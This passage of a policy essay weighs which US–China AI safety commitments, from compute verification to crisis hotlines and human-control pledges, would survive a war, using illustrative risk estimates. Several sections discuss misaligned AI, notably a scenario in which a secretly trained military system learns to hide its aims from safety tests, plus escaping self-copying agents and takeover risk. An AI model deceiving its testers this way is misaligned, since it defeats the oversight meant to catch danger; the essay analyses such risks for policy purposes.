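India and Pakistan solved a similar problem by exchanging lists of their nuclear sites and promising not to attack them. The United States and China could copy this, but the promise would be weaker because an enemy may use a data centre, unlike a reactor, to plan supplies or select targets, so bombing it could help to win a battle. Compute verification therefore fails the third survival condition first, because it reveals targets and secrets. Inspections would end soon afterwards anyway, because they need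 fresh cooperation.

### The MIRI draft in a war between its two leaders

None of the treaty's fifteen articles covers a war between the United States and China, and several would stop working in one. The two countries are the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which can act only by consensus. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the council's approval and a team that the inspected state accepts. Either country could therefore block every challenge inspection in its own territory without breaking the treaty.

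Another article requires states to switch off AI chips if inspectors can't be confident about how they are being used, and inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off. If both countries expelled the inspectors, both would have to shut down their data centres just when their armed forces needed them most, and neither would do it.

The withdrawal article has a similar problem. A state may leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests. A war over Taiwan could arguably qualify, since Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. But the state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the council approves or make them permanently unusable. A government at war would be very unlikely to hand its AI chips to a council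 that includes its enemy.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with. He chose it to let signatories stay ahead of an outside country that was catching up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months. This notice period is more realistic than a year but still far too long for a government under attack.

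Scher and colleagues made leaving the agreement difficult because one withdrawal could restart the race to superintelligence. That might work in peacetime, but in wartime a state that wanted to leave would probably just break the agreement. A suspension clause would suit a war better, since it could stop inspections when fighting began, keep the limit on training in force, and set a date after the ceasefire for inspectors to return. The limit might still fail because neither side could check it, but both would already have agreed to let inspectors back in.

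The article on "Protective Actions" might even make a war worse. It allows a state to sabotage or bomb facilities if it has credible evidence of forbidden AI work there, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues forbid using it as a pretext for wider military aims. But a government that wanted to destroy its enemy's data centres could easily claim such evidence, especially after inspectors had left. The council reviews these attacks but decides by consensus, so the attacker could probably block a finding against itself.

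Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger alternative, in which the two countries install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Such a switch could work without further cooperation from the enemy, but each side would want to use its switch first and to disable the one in its own data centres beforehand.

### What satellites and intelligence could still see

Satellites and spies would keep working after the inspectors left, at least in a limited war. They could see more at larger sites. The table uses Scher and colleagues' ratings of satellite and aerial surveillance, and their estimates of how long each cluster would take to reach the banned amount of training.

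| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Satellites and aircraft | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | 12 days |
| 100 | Not useful | 117 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, so satellites are much more useful for spotting preparations for the largest training runs than for enforcing a low limit.

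Satellites are also better at spotting construction than finished buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could probably track the construction of an underwater data centre but would have much more trouble detecting it once complete. Repairing hardware underwater would be very hard, though, and according to the paper an ordinary industrial building would be an easier disguise. Deliveries and staff would attract little attention there. A war would give both sides another reason to hide their chips, since hidden chips are harder to bomb.

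Satellite images of power lines and waste heat can suggest that a building is full of computers, but they can't show whether those computers are training a new model or running an old one, let alone whether the new model deceives its testers. Intercepted messages or an informant might reveal this, but informants would be harder to find during a war. The MIRI draft encourages employees to report violations and offers them asylum, but in wartime they could be executed for treason if they did.

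Satellite coverage would get worse as the war went on. Under the draft treaty, states would agree not to interfere with the satellites used to verify compliance, but some of those satellites would also be guiding attacks. Both sides would therefore want to jam or blind them, and a general war might leave few of them working.

Each government would immediately stop sharing its chips' locations with the enemy, because the enemy could use them to target missiles. The last shared register of chips would help until it went out of date, because analysts could compare new satellite images with it. That would happen soon, since someone could build a large data centre in about four months. Each government could keep tracking its own chips, which needs no cooperation from the enemy and might help it find an escaped AI system on its own territory.

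Inspectors might leave sealed recorders behind and collect them after the war. Iran and the IAEA tried something like this in February 2021, when Iran let the agency's cameras continue recording at some sites but kept the footage. Iran removed many of the cameras in June 2022, and the agency never received the footage.

### Joint evaluations and the tests that remain

In a joint evaluation, two governments agree on a dangerous ability to test for, such as breaking into computer networks. Their experts get access to a model, try to draw out its best performance and compare results. British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. The United States and China have only discussed exchanging testing practices.

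Testing methods can also make models more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which testers use to find out what a model can do at its best and which some developers have since built into their systems. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a rival a score to aim for when it tries to develop that ability. Joint tests may require access to the model and the testing computers, and a hostile visitor could tamper with either.

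In a war, the need for secrecy would be the first thing to make joint evaluations fail. If Chinese testers knew which inputs made an American military planning system misread a map, the Chinese armed forces would try to use those inputs. To make a model safe, its developers need to know how it fails, and an enemy could use the same knowledge to attack it. The MIRI draft tries to reduce this risk by having the treaty's own technical staff do the testing and by denying each state access to the other's models unless the owner agrees. But the staff may share detailed results if their director thinks this could help to prevent human extinction, and another article gives the United States and China all the staff's information relevant to compliance. The staff also answer to the council on which both enemies sit, and they would probably stop work when fighting began.

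Published tests would still be available. Inspect, the British institute's software for testing AI models, is open source, so a Chinese laboratory could keep using its copy after all contact had ended. Similarly, if an American laboratory had published a way that models hide their abilities from testers, Chinese engineers could look for it in their own systems throughout the war. This knowledge would lose value as models changed, particularly since models can often tell when someone is testing them, and a test that worked well in the first month might miss most of the deception a year later.

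Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a form of cooperation that depends less on continuing contact. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods of detecting dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. In a war, generals would want to know how the 2 percent gain in capability might be used on the battlefield, so new exchanges would probably stop. Techniques already shared would remain in use if they helped the country using them.

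Sheehan's other aim is for each side to understand how the other manages AI risks. Without information, he argues, leaders will assume their rival has given up on safety. A war would cut off most of that information, but earlier meetings could still help a little. An American official who had seen that Chinese engineers understood the danger would have some reason to expect them to keep testing for it, but could not be sure.

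### Which research rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

They judged four areas of technical cooperation by whether working together might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone an opportunity for sabotage.

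| Area | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification methods | Hidden flaws that let a state fake compliance, and disclosure of hardware details | Less difficult |
| Shared protocols and good practice | States may bend the standards to suit themselves | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Partners can misuse it or tamper with it | More difficult |
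| Evaluation methods | Testing techniques may strengthen a rival's models | More difficult |

Countries can cooperate much more safely on verification research than on verification itself. Teams from two countries can design a tamper-proof camera together without learning where either country keeps its chips, and publishing the design would help outsiders find hidden flaws. Cooperating on protocols is safer still, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues' judgements seem sound for peacetime, but they did not measure how much each kind of cooperation would reduce AI risk or consider what states would share while fighting each other.

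Shared research would probably fail first in a war because it would look like weakness. Politicians and newspapers can easily attack a public programme with the enemy's scientists, and cancelling it does little short-term harm. A government might cancel it during the crisis before the war to punish the other side, much as India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty.

Papers and agreed protocols would outlast the programme. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on a common definition of an AI incident. Such a definition could help officials write and understand an emergency warning during a war, even if they had stopped meeting years before.

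Trained people would remain too, but governments might not trust them or might give them other work. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his American security clearance in 1950 because of alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme. A government that suspects its foreign-born AI safety researchers could lose them to the enemy. Governments may also move researchers they trust from testing models to building weapons.

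### How ideas about nuclear locks reached the Soviet Union

Sharing a safety idea that could work without continuing contact has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describe how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States would benefit if fewer Soviet officers could fire a weapon without permission, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. Once Soviet engineers understood the idea, they could develop it themselves.

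The case is encouraging but limited, because the two countries were rivals at peace and Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. Public evidence doesn't show how much American help contributed to the Soviet locks. The United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for similar technology in the 1990s, when the locks had become more complex and closely tied to warhead design.

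AI safeguards probably differ in the same way. Advice to keep launch codes on hardware that no AI system can reach fits in one sentence and reveals nothing. A method of finding deception inside a particular model may need months of joint work and access to the model. Governments should share such methods before a war if they can. Simple advice is less urgent, because they might be able to pass it to an enemy even during the war.

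### Does deep cooperation die first?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a good test because it combined inspections, notifications and numerical limits. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them and complained that Western sanctions made it harder for its inspectors to travel. Notifications about the movement and status of weapons continued through the first year of the war.

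President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He objected that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while, he claimed, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Russia then stopped sending the treaty's notifications, and the United States stopped most of its own that June. Both countries kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until it expired in February 2026.

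So the deepest part ended first and the thinnest lasted longest, as the survival conditions predict. But the pandemic had already stopped the inspections, and refusing to restart them was easier than expelling inspectors would have been. The numerical limits also became harder to check, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. By early 2025 the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the previous year, although it did not think any excess was large.

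Iran is closer to the case of a country under direct attack. Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. IAEA inspectors stayed in Iran during the fighting but could not visit the sites. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency and accused it of helping prepare the way for the attack, and the inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By November they had visited other undamaged sites but not the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

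The inspectors thus lost access to the sites that mattered most, though they kept some access to the least sensitive ones. This happened even though the IAEA was not fighting Iran, whereas American inspectors in China, or Chinese inspectors in the United States, would be working for the host country's enemy.

The International Space Station is the main exception. Americans and Russians have continued to live on it together since Russia invaded Ukraine. The American astronaut Mark Vande Hei came home in a Russian capsule a month after the invasion, and that July the two space agencies agreed to keep carrying each other's crews. The project involves cooperation at least as close as any AI safety programme that governments have seriously discussed.

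The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely because neither the United States nor Russia could easily leave. The American side supplied much of the Russian side's electricity, and Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the station in orbit. A sudden break would have endangered each country's own crew and an expensive laboratory, while continuing revealed few military secrets. Other space projects with Russia lacked this protection. Europe suspended a joint Mars rover mission within a month of the invasion, since stopping it put no one's life at risk.

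The United States armed Ukraine but was not directly at war with Russia, so the station shows that deep cooperation can survive extreme hostility, but not that it can survive American and Russian forces killing each other. The Indus treaty's joint commission, which outlasted three wars, is better evidence that cooperation can survive direct fighting, but its work revealed few military secrets.

AI safety work has no mutual dependence comparable to the Space Station's. If China and the United States ended a joint research programme, both could continue alone. They could create some dependence by building a shared research cluster that needed staff and parts from both countries. But it would probably be small compared with their own data centres, and either could abandon it with little loss. The Space Station therefore offers little reason to expect deep AI commitments to survive a war.

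### What war ends and what it leaves

The ratings apply to the commitment itself, not to what it leaves behind.

| Commitment | Fails first on | What war ends | What it leaves | Limited war | General war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips | Revealing targets | New registers and notice of chip movements | The last register, useful for a few months | Poor | Poor |
| On-site inspection | Revealing targets | Access to data centres | At best, sealed records to read after the war | Poor | Poor |
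| Chip-based reporting | Revealing targets | Reports to the enemy | Each government's tracking of its own chips | Poor | Poor |
| Satellites and intelligence | Survival of equipment | The promise not to interfere with them | A view of large sites, but little idea of what the chips are doing | Fair | Poor |
| Joint evaluations | Revealing secrets | Access to models and new results | Published tests and known failure modes | Poor | Poor |
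| Shared research | Looking weak | Joint projects and exchanges of staff | Papers, agreed definitions and trained people | Poor | Poor |

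## Estimating how much misalignment risk the surviving measures remove

The earlier ratings cover only how likely each commitment is to survive a war. To compare a hotline that might last with inspections that almost certainly wouldn't, we also need to estimate how much misalignment risk each would remove, which nobody has measured. Rough estimates show which assumptions matter most to the comparison, but they can't settle it.

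### Three inputs for each measure

For any one measure, the expected cut in misalignment risk is

**relative reduction = s × a × e.**

- *s* is the chance that both sides honour the measure during the war.
- *a* is the share of catastrophe paths that the measure affects. A path is a chain of events leading from a misaligned AI system to a catastrophe, and likelier paths count for more.
- *e* is how far the measure cuts the risk on those paths when it works.

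Risk analysts in other fields break problems up in a similar way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt those analysts' methods to AI by estimating how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. They have tested the approach mainly on cyberattacks but intend it for loss of control as well. They think separate numbers make it easier to find where people disagree.

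Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, multiplies guesses like this to judge whether the threat of Chinese attacks would delay an American superintelligence by at least six months. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70 percent, the chance that it would then attack American AI projects at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent, which gives a product of about 25 percent. Delaney treats the three steps as "largely independent", but also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation, and that a war over Taiwan would make such attacks seem less outlandish. Wartime estimates of *s*, *a* and *e* are also hard to treat as independent, because one event can change several of them at once.

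### A worked example

Suppose misaligned AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during a limited war if neither side honours any of the measures below. That figure and the inputs in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Measure | *s* | *a* | *e* | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline with notification | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Restraint on releasing self-copying systems | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.6% |
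| Human control | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Compute verification | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | 3% |

If the three thin measures are independent, they leave 0.94 × 0.904 × 0.93, or about 79 percent, of the risk. Together they remove about 21 percent, slightly less than the sum of their separate reductions, because each acts on the risk that the others leave. The risk falls from 2 percent to 1.58 percent, or from 20 catastrophes to about 16 in a thousand such wars.

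In this example, compute verification affects every path but removes only 3 percent of the risk, because it is very unlikely to last. Its chance of lasting would have to reach 35 percent for it to remove as much risk as the whole thin set (0.35 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.21).

Setting *a* at 1 for verification is also generous. Limits on training do nothing about dangerous systems that already exist when the war begins. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then need more invasive measures to control the use of AI as well as its training. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of war, a hidden cluster could reach the same level with a ninth of the computation. If *a* were 0.5, verification would need a 70 percent chance of lasting to match the thin set.

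Even if all three thin measures were certain to last, they would remove only about 40 percent of the risk, leaving a risk of 1.2 percent. Making them more durable could therefore at most double their effect.

In a general war their effect would be much smaller. If the chances of lasting fell to 0.1 for the hotline, 0.1 for the restraint on self-copying systems and 0.4 for human control, the three would remove about 7 percent of the misalignment risk. The starting risk would also differ, since bombing might destroy many of the data centres that a dangerous system would need.

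### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The chance of lasting has the most evidence, though all of it is indirect. Hotlines have a record of answered and ignored calls. But someone also has to notice the accident, report it to the government, send the warning and get the enemy to act on it. An overall chance of 0.5 requires a chance of about 0.84 at each of the four steps, which looks optimistic after the delays of 2026. The 0.4 for self-copying systems relies on analogies with poison gas and computer worms. The 0.7 for human control relies mainly on leaders' interest in keeping nuclear weapons in their own hands, so it would be far too high for the wider pledge on major military action.

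The share of paths affected is mostly guesswork. No misaligned AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no record of the paths to one. Even for ordinary risks, Murray and colleagues find little data on harm that can be traced to AI. Memorable cases can also distort a guess. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who puts too much weight on a recent, high-profile failure. The break-in at Hugging Face could similarly lead analysts to overestimate how many catastrophes would begin with agents escaping across networks, where a hotline helps most. The 0.3 for self-copying systems is probably too high because that restraint covers only deliberate releases.

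The measures' effects on those paths are also guesses, except for the restraint on self-copying systems. If neither side releases one, that path is almost closed by definition, and the estimate is 0.8 rather than 1 because criminals or third countries could still release one. For human control, the single figure of 0.5 covers situations as different as Petrov's false alarm and the Patriot crew's one minute to decide.

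Leaders would mostly keep human control of their nuclear weapons even without a pledge, so a pledge should be credited only with the difference it makes. If the chance of their keeping control were 0.6 without a pledge and 0.7 with one, the pledge would add only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percent, rather than 7.

The next table changes some of the weaker inputs.

| Change | Thin set removes | Risk left |
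|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.58% |
| Self-copying restraint: *s* is 0.1, not 0.4 | 15% | 1.71% |
| Self-copying restraint: *a* is 0.1, not 0.3 | 15% | 1.69% |
| Hotline: *s* is 0.2, not 0.5 | 18% | 1.64% |
| Human control: only the 0.1 that the pledge adds | 16% | 1.68% |
| All four changes | 4% | 1.92% |

No single change makes the thin measures useless, but all four together nearly do. Compute verification would then need only a 7 percent chance of lasting to match them, so the thin set's advantage over deep measures is less secure than the first table suggests. Halving all nine of the thin set's original inputs would reduce the total even more, from 21 percent to less than 3.

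The inputs are unlikely to all be too high by half. Murray and colleagues account for this uncertainty by giving each input a most likely value and a range, then running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The simulations show how often the total is very low or very high. They can't correct a wrong range, though, and nobody knows a sensible range for *a*.

New evidence can still improve the estimates. Suppose a government that would ignore the hotline in a war has a 60 percent chance of ignoring a call in a peacetime crisis, while one that would honour it has a 30 percent chance. One ignored call should then lower *s* from 0.5 to 0.33, and the hotline's contribution from 6 percent to 4 percent.

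### When the measures fail together

The 21 percent figure assumes that if one measure collapses, the others are no less likely to last. That is doubtful, because a single crisis could end several of them within a week.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlation between failures can matter. They imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10 percent. They discuss technical methods of aligning AI, not treaties, but one shared cause of failure they describe would apply to both. This is unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", meaning the loss, often in performance, that comes from making a system safe. Governments at war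 would be especially unwilling to accept it.

Because the thin measures aren't backups for one another in this way, failing together would barely change their average effect. If their survival were linked as closely as their separate chances of lasting allow, they would remove about 20 percent of the risk on average instead of 21. But the chance that none of them lasts would rise from 9 percent to 30 percent, so governments shouldn't plan as if they could count on the average.

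The total also depends little on how much the measures' paths overlap. It would be about 23 percent if no two measures affected the same path, and about 18 percent if the smaller sets of paths lay entirely inside the larger ones.

The measures remove less risk if the conditions that end them also make misaligned AI more dangerous. Suppose a war is equally likely to stay calm, with a 1 percent misalignment risk, or to become desperate, with a 3 percent risk. In the calm war, the chances of lasting are 0.8 for the hotline, 0.7 for the self-copying restraint and 0.9 for human control. In the desperate war, they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. All the averages match the original example, but the thin set now removes only about 15 percent of the risk, because its measures are more likely to last in the calm war, where there is less risk to remove. This seems more realistic than assuming independence, since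 a losing government has more reason both to cut safety tests and to abandon restraints.

### Preventing loss of control or limiting the damage

Among the thin measures, only keeping cyber units from releasing self-copying systems mainly prevents loss of control. A hotline with notification limits the harm once a system is loose by helping to contain it and making mistaken retaliation less likely. Human control of weapons also mainly limits the harm, because a misaligned system that can't fire a weapon has one less way to kill people.

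Without the restraint on self-copying systems, the other two measures would remove about 13 percent of the risk, nearly all of it by limiting damage. That reduction is worth having, but it depends on people noticing the problem while they can still act, and they might not if a capable system hid well.

The thin measures restrict what a dangerous system can access or help after an incident. None of them makes an AI system less capable or less inclined to deceive its developers. Compute verification could limit capability, and joint evaluations and shared research could help developers find a harmful propensity. But a war would probably end those commitments first.

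### A misaligned system trained in secret

Suppose that four months into a war over Taiwan, one government orders a laboratory to train an AI system to plan military supplies. The government puts the chips in a hardened underground site and gives the engineers six weeks. They skip the slower safety tests, and the system learns to hide its real aims during the remaining ones.

None of the thin measures would help, even if all of them were working. The engineers wouldn't send a warning, because they wouldn't know anything was wrong. Nobody would have released a self-copying system, and officers would still approve every major attack, though increasingly on the AI's advice. The enemy's satellites might at best detect construction or unusual power use.

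Such sites are plausible. Delaney suggests that the United States might respond to attacks by moving AI development to hardened underground data centres or spreading it across many locations. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realise how superintelligence would affect their power.

Wartime pressure could also lead both countries to rely on alignment techniques with the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways in which they might fail. The inexpensive techniques that fit easily into current training, such as rewarding a model for answers people rate highly, shared almost all of the weaknesses. Techniques that avoided most of them had a high safety tax, meaning they made models more expensive to develop or less capable. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded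 projects might be better able to accept this tax because they face less commercial pressure. In a war, however, a secret government project might be under more pressure than any company.

If the original shares left out secret training, and it accounted for half of the total risk, the thin set would remove about 10 percent of the total instead of 21.

### Whether thin measures give false comfort

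Thin measures could do harm by making leaders feel safer than they are. A government with a hotline and a pledge on human control may connect AI to more of its forces, or reject tougher rules because it thinks the problem is under control. In the example, this false confidence would cancel the whole benefit if it raised the starting risk from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. With the four pessimistic changes, a rise to 2.1 percent would be enough.

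This objection is strongest against vague promises, such as the Trump–Xi understanding on human control. Rediff's headline, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), implies a firm agreement, but the American and Chinese accounts in the article don't match. Bessent said that US–China competition would not affect the understanding, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, but war would test it much harder. Kitsch Liao told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If leaders believe the pledge already protects them, they may reconsider later than they should.

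Practising a measure makes it much less likely to give false comfort. If a test warning takes nine days to reach the right official, everyone involved learns that the hotline doesn't work yet. Leaders also need to hear how much risk remains, which in the example is more than three-quarters of the original. Testing thin measures and describing them honestly is a better response to the danger of complacency than going without them.

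### Whether only strict limits would be enough

Scher and colleagues at MIRI call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for misalignment and AI takeover. The halt would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. Barnett and Scher compare four futures and rate the risk of losing control as low only with a halt. They rate it medium if countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage, and high if the US government races ahead or leaves AI companies lightly regulated.

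The MIRI researchers start from a much larger danger than 2 percent. They report that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and that 38 percent of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. These figures cover AI's whole future rather than one war, so they can't simply replace the 2 percent. But if the risk in a war were 10 percent, the thin set would leave 7.9 percent, and anyone who finds 10 percent unacceptable would surely find 7.9 percent unacceptable too.

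Scher and colleagues are right that thin measures wouldn't be sufficient, but a smaller reduction in risk may still be worthwhile. They say that a halt of only five years might reduce risk substantially. The harder problem is that a halt would also have to survive the war. A halt that removed 90 percent of the risk while it lasted would need about a 23 percent chance of lasting to match the thin measures. Its effect would also fade without global enforcement, since Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would then catch up in a couple of years. The two countries meant to lead the enforcing coalition would be at war with each other.

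R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes nearly the opposite view. It supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits on American AI companies, because other countries could use the time to catch up or move ahead. That objection is serious for a halt that only one side keeps, but weaker for one that both sides can verify, which the MIRI draft tries to provide.

The two camps disagree much less about first steps. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their halt in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and R Street also wants Washington to use the talks to set up crisis channels. A government could therefore start on the thin measures before deciding who is right about a halt.

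### What deep measures could do before a war

A commitment that ends on the first day of a war may already have prevented a catastrophe. Suppose the war follows five years of peace, with a total misalignment risk of 5 percent over those years. Compute verification that cut this risk by 60 percent would remove 3 percentage points. The thin set would remove 0.42 points from the 2 percent wartime risk, about a seventh as much. On these numbers, verification would be worth more even if governments had only a 15 percent chance of putting it in place before the war.

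The comparison overstates verification's advantage, because thin measures would also do some good in peacetime. The objection is still largely correct, because ranking commitments only by how well they survive a war would lead governments to neglect the years in which they can do the most. Governments also have little need to choose between the two, since a warning desk costs almost nothing compared with inspecting data centres.

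Deep measures carry one wartime danger of their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips still exist, a country that broke the agreement could move quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take a decade or more. If inspections and limits collapsed together, both countries could begin the war with many chips available and a strong suspicion that the other had already started training. The measures would still have reduced risk in peacetime, but they might only have postponed part of it. That makes it important to agree in advance which limits continue after the inspectors leave.

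### What to rehearse, define and publish before a war

**Drills should test whether engineers can act on a hotline warning, as well as whether the line works.** In the example, raising the hotline's chance of lasting from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the thin set's total from 21 to 23 percent. Raising its effect from 0.3 to 0.5 instead increases the total to about 24 percent. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an incident involving AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. Officials could practise giving that assurance in a drill where an AI agent escapes from one country into the other's power grid.

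Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that American and Chinese officials can keep such exchanges going if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both get something useful from it. They recommend learning from the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea. Broad talks are more fragile. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or failed over unrelated issues, even in peacetime. Some groundwork can happen outside government, such as the quiet work in Shanghai and Beijing that Kelly and Beall describe in *Ahead of Beijing*, which aims to test frameworks and build relationships for talks on loss of control.

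**Officials need to define the words that officers and engineers would otherwise argue about.** The most urgent are "incident", "release" and "major". Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent described shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents as the step after opening an incident line. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns. The warning channel is still only planned, so there is time to settle these definitions before habits form. Officials also need to say what a person must be able to see and refuse under "human control", because a signature alone could satisfy the present wording.

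**The United States and China should publish whatever would still be useful after contact between them ends.** Publishing one agreed sentence on human control, in English and Chinese, would take little effort and would remove the doubt about what Trump and Xi accepted. The two governments could also publish their rule against releasing self-copying systems and the safety tests that don't reveal military weaknesses. Methods for finding deception deserve priority because they are among the few things that might help an enemy's engineers with a system they are training in secret.

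A country can make some preparations without the other's cooperation. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, before they decide whether to use it. Each country could start with its own data centres. Delaney recommends verification research regardless of one's view on threats to sabotage AI projects, because the research would make a later agreement possible. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve, which would help if a wartime laboratory found that its usual method had failed.

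The most valuable domestic preparation would be a rule that also covers secret military projects. It should list the tests that no wartime order can waive, and name someone outside the project who has clearance to see the results and authority to stop training. Commanders would resist such a rule far more once a war had begun, so governments need to adopt it in peacetime.
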